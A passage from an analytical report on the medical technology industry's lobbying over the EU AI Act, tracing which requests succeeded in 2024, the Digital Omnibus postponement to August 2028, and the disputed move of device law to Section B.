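Parliament gave up the clause quickly. The Council's note of November 2023 records that the negotiators had provisionally agreed Articles 8 to 12 at the trilogues of July and October. They replaced the clause with the option to integrate testing and documentation under Article 8(2). The note gives no reason. MedTech Europe raised the issue again in March 2024, when it asked how far conformity with device law would count as conformity with the AI Act.

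In an undated leaflet on the proposal, COCIR had also called for moving the device regulations to Section B of the list of product laws, amending the safety and performance requirements in device law to cover AI, and having the Medical Device Coordination Group write guidance. This went further than MedTech Europe's clause, which would have left the AI Act to fill the gaps in device law. The 2024 Act left the device regulations in Section A, but the issue came up again when the EU reopened the law in 2025.

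### Should both laws apply?

The main argument for applying both laws is that device law leaves gaps. The MDR, for example, has no detailed rules on bias in training data, and COCIR conceded that the AI Act "fills a gap on data and data governance". BVMed's defence of biased devices shows why this gap matters. As with the lung-nodule software, a good overall detection rate can hide poor results for women. BVMed reasonably argues that banning such a system could harm the patients it helps, but the Act requires only appropriate measures against bias, not its complete absence.

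The MDR has no concept of a deployer, as the German Medical Association (2026) pointed out, so it also leaves undefined what hospitals and other deployers must do after a device is sold. Article 26 of the AI Act requires them to assign human oversight, control the input data and report incidents. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the German TÜV association also opposed taking devices out of the AI Act. Some of its members are notified bodies with a commercial interest in testing.

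Industry groups reply that the EU should fill any gaps within device law. MedTech Europe took this view in 2020. In October 2026 it joined COCIR and four other organisations in asking for a single regulatory path, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Dispositivi medici con AI. Sei organizzazioni europee chiedono un unico percorso regolatorio* (2026). COCIR claimed that the proposed Act would raise compliance costs by 30–40% and make assessments take three times as long as in the United States. Its leaflet includes no calculation for either figure, so both are weak evidence of the burden.

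The gaps in device law are a stronger objection to COCIR's plan than to MedTech Europe's clause. Hospitals' duties would still have applied under the clause, because device law does not address them. Under COCIR's plan to use Section B, they would not have applied directly, and the EU would have had to write them into device law. The better argument against the clause was that it was vague about which duties device law already addressed.

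| Request | Final text of 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight suited to context | Measures must match risk, autonomy and context of use | Met |
| A safe stop | System must halt in a safe state; no exception where intervention adds risk | Largely met |
| Remove "during the period in which the AI system is in use" | Phrase kept | Refused |
| Data need not be error-free | Free of errors "to the best extent possible" | Largely met |
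| General legal ground for processing personal data | Permission only for work on bias | Refused |
| Narrower definition of AI | System must infer how to generate outputs; list of techniques removed | Largely met |
| Definition of risk | Almost the same as in the MDR | Met |
| Definition of harm | None | Refused |
| Standards consistent with device standards | Commission must ask for consistency | Met, but the result depends on the standards bodies |
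| Exclude medical technologies | Devices remain in scope | Refused |
| Narrower high-risk class for devices | Exemption only for Annex III uses | Refused |
| Exempt clinical investigations and performance studies | No explicit exemption | Not met in the Act; largely met by the 2025 guidance |
| No separate post-market monitoring template | Template kept, but its elements can go into the existing plan | Partly met |
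| Deemed-fulfilled clause | Option to integrate testing and documentation | Refused |
| COCIR: move device law to Section B | Device law stays in Section A | Refused |

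## Did it win the later application date, and what happened when the Act was reopened?

The high-risk duties for AI medical devices will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than the 2024 Act required. MedTech Europe had wanted a delay. It had also wanted the EU to move device law to Section B, so that AI requirements would reach its members through the MDR and IVDR, but the EU moved machinery law instead. A separate proposal to revise device law could still move it to Section B.

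### The 2027 date

Under Article 113 of the 2024 Act, most rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, including the high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. Article 6(1), which classifies AI in regulated products as high-risk, and the duties that follow from it were to apply from 2 August 2027.

The extra year for products came out of a disagreement over when the whole Act should apply. In April 2021 the Commission proposed that the Act should apply 24 months after it entered into force. The Council wanted 36 months and Parliament kept 24. The negotiators settled on 24 months for most of the Act and 36 for AI in regulated products.

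MedTech Europe's position papers from September 2020 to March 2024 do not list a longer transition among their requests. The association may have raised the matter privately, and the extra year plainly suited its members, but makers of toys, lifts and other Section A products got it too. Any influence MedTech Europe had on the 2027 date is therefore undocumented.

Under Article 111(2) of the 2024 Act, a high-risk system on the market before 2 August 2026 has to comply only if its design changes significantly after that date. When the Commission reopened the Act, it proposed tying this cut-off to the new start dates, so a delay would also let more devices onto the market before the duties began.

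### A further year

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The main problem was that the technical standards were late, which left companies without an agreed way to show compliance. The Commission wanted the duties for AI in products to start 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 August 2028. The final law sets 2 August 2028 as the fixed start date.

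| Text | Start of high-risk duties for AI devices |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | 24 months after entry into force |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | 36 months after entry into force |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | 24 months after entry into force |
| AI Act, 2024 | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's omnibus proposal, November 2025 | 12 months after the Commission confirms that support is available, or 2 August 2028 if earlier |
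| Digital Omnibus on AI, 2026 | 2 August 2028 |

In its June 2026 reaction to the deal, MedTech Europe (2026) wrote that the postponement reflected one of its key recommendations. The postponement did reflect that recommendation, but the 2028 date was already in the Commission's proposal, so lobbying during the negotiations could at most have helped to protect it.

The association also gave the old start date for medical technologies as 2 August 2026, but Article 113 set it at 2 August 2027 for most devices, so their delay is one year rather than two. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the published omnibus, confirms that the last of the original rules were due on the 2027 date.

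The same confusion affected the association's public case. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Alexander Olbrechts (2026), MedTech Europe's director for digital health, warned that the original high-risk obligations would apply unless the EU adopted the omnibus before 2 August 2026. The warning was correct for Annex III uses, which include a few medical products, such as systems for triaging emergency patients. Most device makers would have had another year.

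### Parliament against the Council

The Commission's omnibus proposal left the MDR and IVDR in Section A. On 26 March 2026 Parliament voted to move them to Section B, the sectoral approach MedTech Europe had been asking for.

Olbrechts argued that the move would not weaken protection. Manufacturers would still have to address risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, but notified bodies would assess these under device law, where they could judge the AI as part of the whole device. He gave the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already show clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, and he wrote that a separate conformity pathway for the AI would repeat that work without adding a meaningful safety check.

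The example is weaker than it looks, because Article 43(3) already puts the AI requirements into the device assessment. Section B would change where the requirements are written and who can amend them. That matters to a manufacturer trying to reconcile two sets of definitions, but there would be one assessment either way.

Olbrechts also welcomed Parliament's decision to keep the substance of the high-risk requirements, and saw a "real risk" that simplification could have removed them. In 2020 the same association had asked the EU to exclude its products from any such law.

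With COCIR and DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's association, MedTech Europe also approached Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, according to its *AI Act deal lands* (2026). The ambassadors mattered most because the Council wanted to keep devices under both laws.

A trilogue on 28 April ended without agreement. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributed the delay to disagreement over Annex I, the list of product laws. The negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May. Medical devices stayed in Section A.

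MedTech Europe wrote that the Council's position had prevailed but did not explain why. A likely reason is that the Council had the stronger bargaining position. Without a deal, the 2024 Act would have stayed as it was, with devices in Section A, so Parliament needed the Council's consent to move them. The Commission's proposal also matched the Council's position on this point. If Parliament had held out, it would have risked missing the August deadline for Annex III uses and losing the postponement that industry wanted.

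Parliament would also have another chance to secure the same move for medical devices, because the Commission had already proposed it in its revision of device law. This may have made it easier to give way in May, but that is an inference from the timetable, and no negotiator is known to have said so.

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The vote formally replaced Parliament's March amendments, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that it entered into force on 27 July, which was six days before the Annex III duties would have started.

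### Why machinery fared better

The omnibus gave machinery the treatment MedTech Europe had wanted for devices. The Machinery Regulation was in Section A, so the Act's high-risk requirements would have applied directly to machines with high-risk AI. The omnibus moved it to Section B, and the requirements will now appear in machinery law itself, according to an explanatory memorandum on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website.

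Machine makers will still have to meet the Act's core high-risk requirements, because the Commission must write them into the Machinery Regulation, along with those on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. According to the explainer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the new rules should apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the duties for devices. Until then, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards adopted under the AI Act.

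MedTech Europe attributed the exemption for industrial AI to "sustained pressure from Germany". The claim comes from a lobby that had just lost, but it fits the legislative record. The Commission's proposal would have amended only the AI Act and a regulation on civil aviation. The final law's title also names the Machinery Regulation, so the negotiators must have added machinery law after November 2025.

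German support can't be the whole explanation, because Germany also has a large medical device industry. Machinery law was a better candidate for the move. The EU adopted the current Machinery Regulation in 2023, while it was negotiating the AI Act, and the regulation has rules on safety components that use machine learning and change their behaviour. The MDR and IVDR date from 2017 and have no comparable rules on AI. In addition, a separate proposal that would have the same effect was pending for medical devices but not for machinery.

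The comparison weakens one argument against MedTech Europe. If the EU can write high-risk requirements into machinery law without giving up the protection they offer, it could in principle do the same for medical devices. But it might not carry over everything that matters for patients. The list for machinery covers the duties of manufacturers, but not those of hospitals and other deployers under Article 26.

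### Limiting duties where device law is equivalent

Device makers got a weaker version of the deemed-fulfilled clause. The omnibus lets the Commission limit specific AI Act duties for Section A products "where, and to the extent that" their sector's law gives equivalent protection of health, safety or fundamental rights.

The Commission does this through delegated acts, detailed rules that it adopts under powers granted in a law and that Parliament or the Council can block. Each act must name the products and duties it covers and set the conditions and scope of the limitation. It must not lower the level of protection.

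The MDR already requires post-market monitoring, for example. If the Commission found the MDR's rules equivalent to the AI Act's, it could remove the overlapping duty for devices. That would be much harder to justify for data governance, because device law has a gap on biased training data.

Parliament's 2023 clause did not say who would judge the overlap, but it would have let manufacturers rely on device law from the first day. Now the Commission judges the overlap, and manufacturers gain nothing until it acts. MedTech Europe reasonably called this new power a "potential mechanism".

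The omnibus contains one automatic rule of the kind MedTech Europe had sought. A product that meets the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. But the Cyber Resilience Act excludes devices under the MDR and IVDR, so the rule is of little use to their makers.

Other changes in the omnibus bear on requests that had failed in 2024:

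- **A narrower high-risk class.** An AI component now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. An AI feature in an MRI scanner that only helps staff to schedule scans should fall outside the class. Software that is itself a medical device, such as the lung-nodule program, gains nothing from this.
- **Testing before approval.** The procedure for testing in real-world conditions now extends to AI in regulated products. Device law on clinical studies continues to apply alongside it. This fills part of the gap that MedTech Europe pointed out in March 2024.
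- **Standards.** The Commission must request standards that build on both the AI Act and the product laws. Manufacturers could then follow one specification for both, if the standards bodies deliver it.
- **Smaller companies.** All small and medium-sized companies, which include most medtech firms, may now use a simplified form of quality management that the 2024 Act reserved for the very smallest.

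### The revision of device law

On 16 December 2025, four weeks after the omnibus, the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR and IVDR, COM(2025) 1023. The proposal followed an evaluation that had found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks in the current rules, according to *Medical devices*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). Most of the proposal has nothing to do with AI, but Article 4 would amend Annex I of the AI Act and move both device regulations to Section B.

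Within a month, the Commission proposed both an omnibus that left devices in Section A and a revision that would take them out. MedTech Europe had backed taking them out, and as soon as the omnibus deal was done, it called the revision "the critical vehicle" for its unresolved concerns.

Parliament and the Council have an equal say in the revision (European Parliament, 2025). Parliament's Committee on Public Health, with Oliver Schenk as rapporteur, voted on it on 3 December 2026. The committee's changes "largely retain the original proposal", according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the same day the TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The RAPS report and this warning suggest that the move to Section B survived the committee, at least in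 some form.

The Council is the greater obstacle. Member states were still examining the proposal in July 2026, according to the International Diabetes Federation's *Simplifying the EU medical devices framework* (2026). The TÜV association renewed its objections in September as EU health ministers met. The governments had refused the same move in May. Health ministries may see the matter differently from the officials who negotiated the omnibus, so the governments could change their minds, but their refusal in May gives MedTech Europe little reason for confidence.

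The critics object for different reasons. In July 2026 the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) commented on Article 4 and applied its comments to both the MDR and the IVDR. Its point that device law does not cover deployers is the strongest objection to the move. A hospital that runs the lung-nodule software would lose its direct duties under Article 26. A duty on the manufacturer can't fully replace them, because a well-tested program can still do harm if a hospital feeds it scans from an unsuitable machine.

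The TÜV association linked the change to a broader loss of independent checks under the revision. In September it described Article 4 as a "sector exit" accompanying the device reform, and asked how the EU could demand AI tests while deleting AI rules. "Sector exit" overstates the change if the EU carries the high-risk requirements over into device law, as it is doing for machinery, but the phrase would be fair if the EU moved the device regulations first and wrote the requirements later.

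BSI made the more practical criticism that the MDR offers notified bodies no single application. The revision could add one, which would help even if devices stayed in Section A.

Industry's case rests on cost and delay. DIGITALEUROPE, which campaigned for the move to Section B, has estimated compliance costs of up to €600,000 for a small company. Much of that cost would probably remain after the move, because a company that has to examine its training data for bias must pay for that work whichever law requires it. The saving would come from dropping duplicated paperwork and conflicting terms, and is likely to be smaller than the estimate.

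MedTech Europe's Olbrechts accepted that leaving the AI safeguards to future rules and standards could create a transition period in which neither regime clearly applied. He wanted the EU to add specific AI requirements, with clear dates, to Annex I of the MDR and IVDR, which sets out their safety and performance requirements, and he supported AI-specific criteria for designating notified bodies. With those conditions, the sectoral approach addresses much of the TÜV association's objection, but not the doctors' point about hospitals.

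Unless the revision takes effect before 2 August 2028, manufacturers will have to comply with the AI Act directly from that date and may have to switch to new device rules soon afterwards. A company preparing now cannot safely assume that Article 4 will become law.
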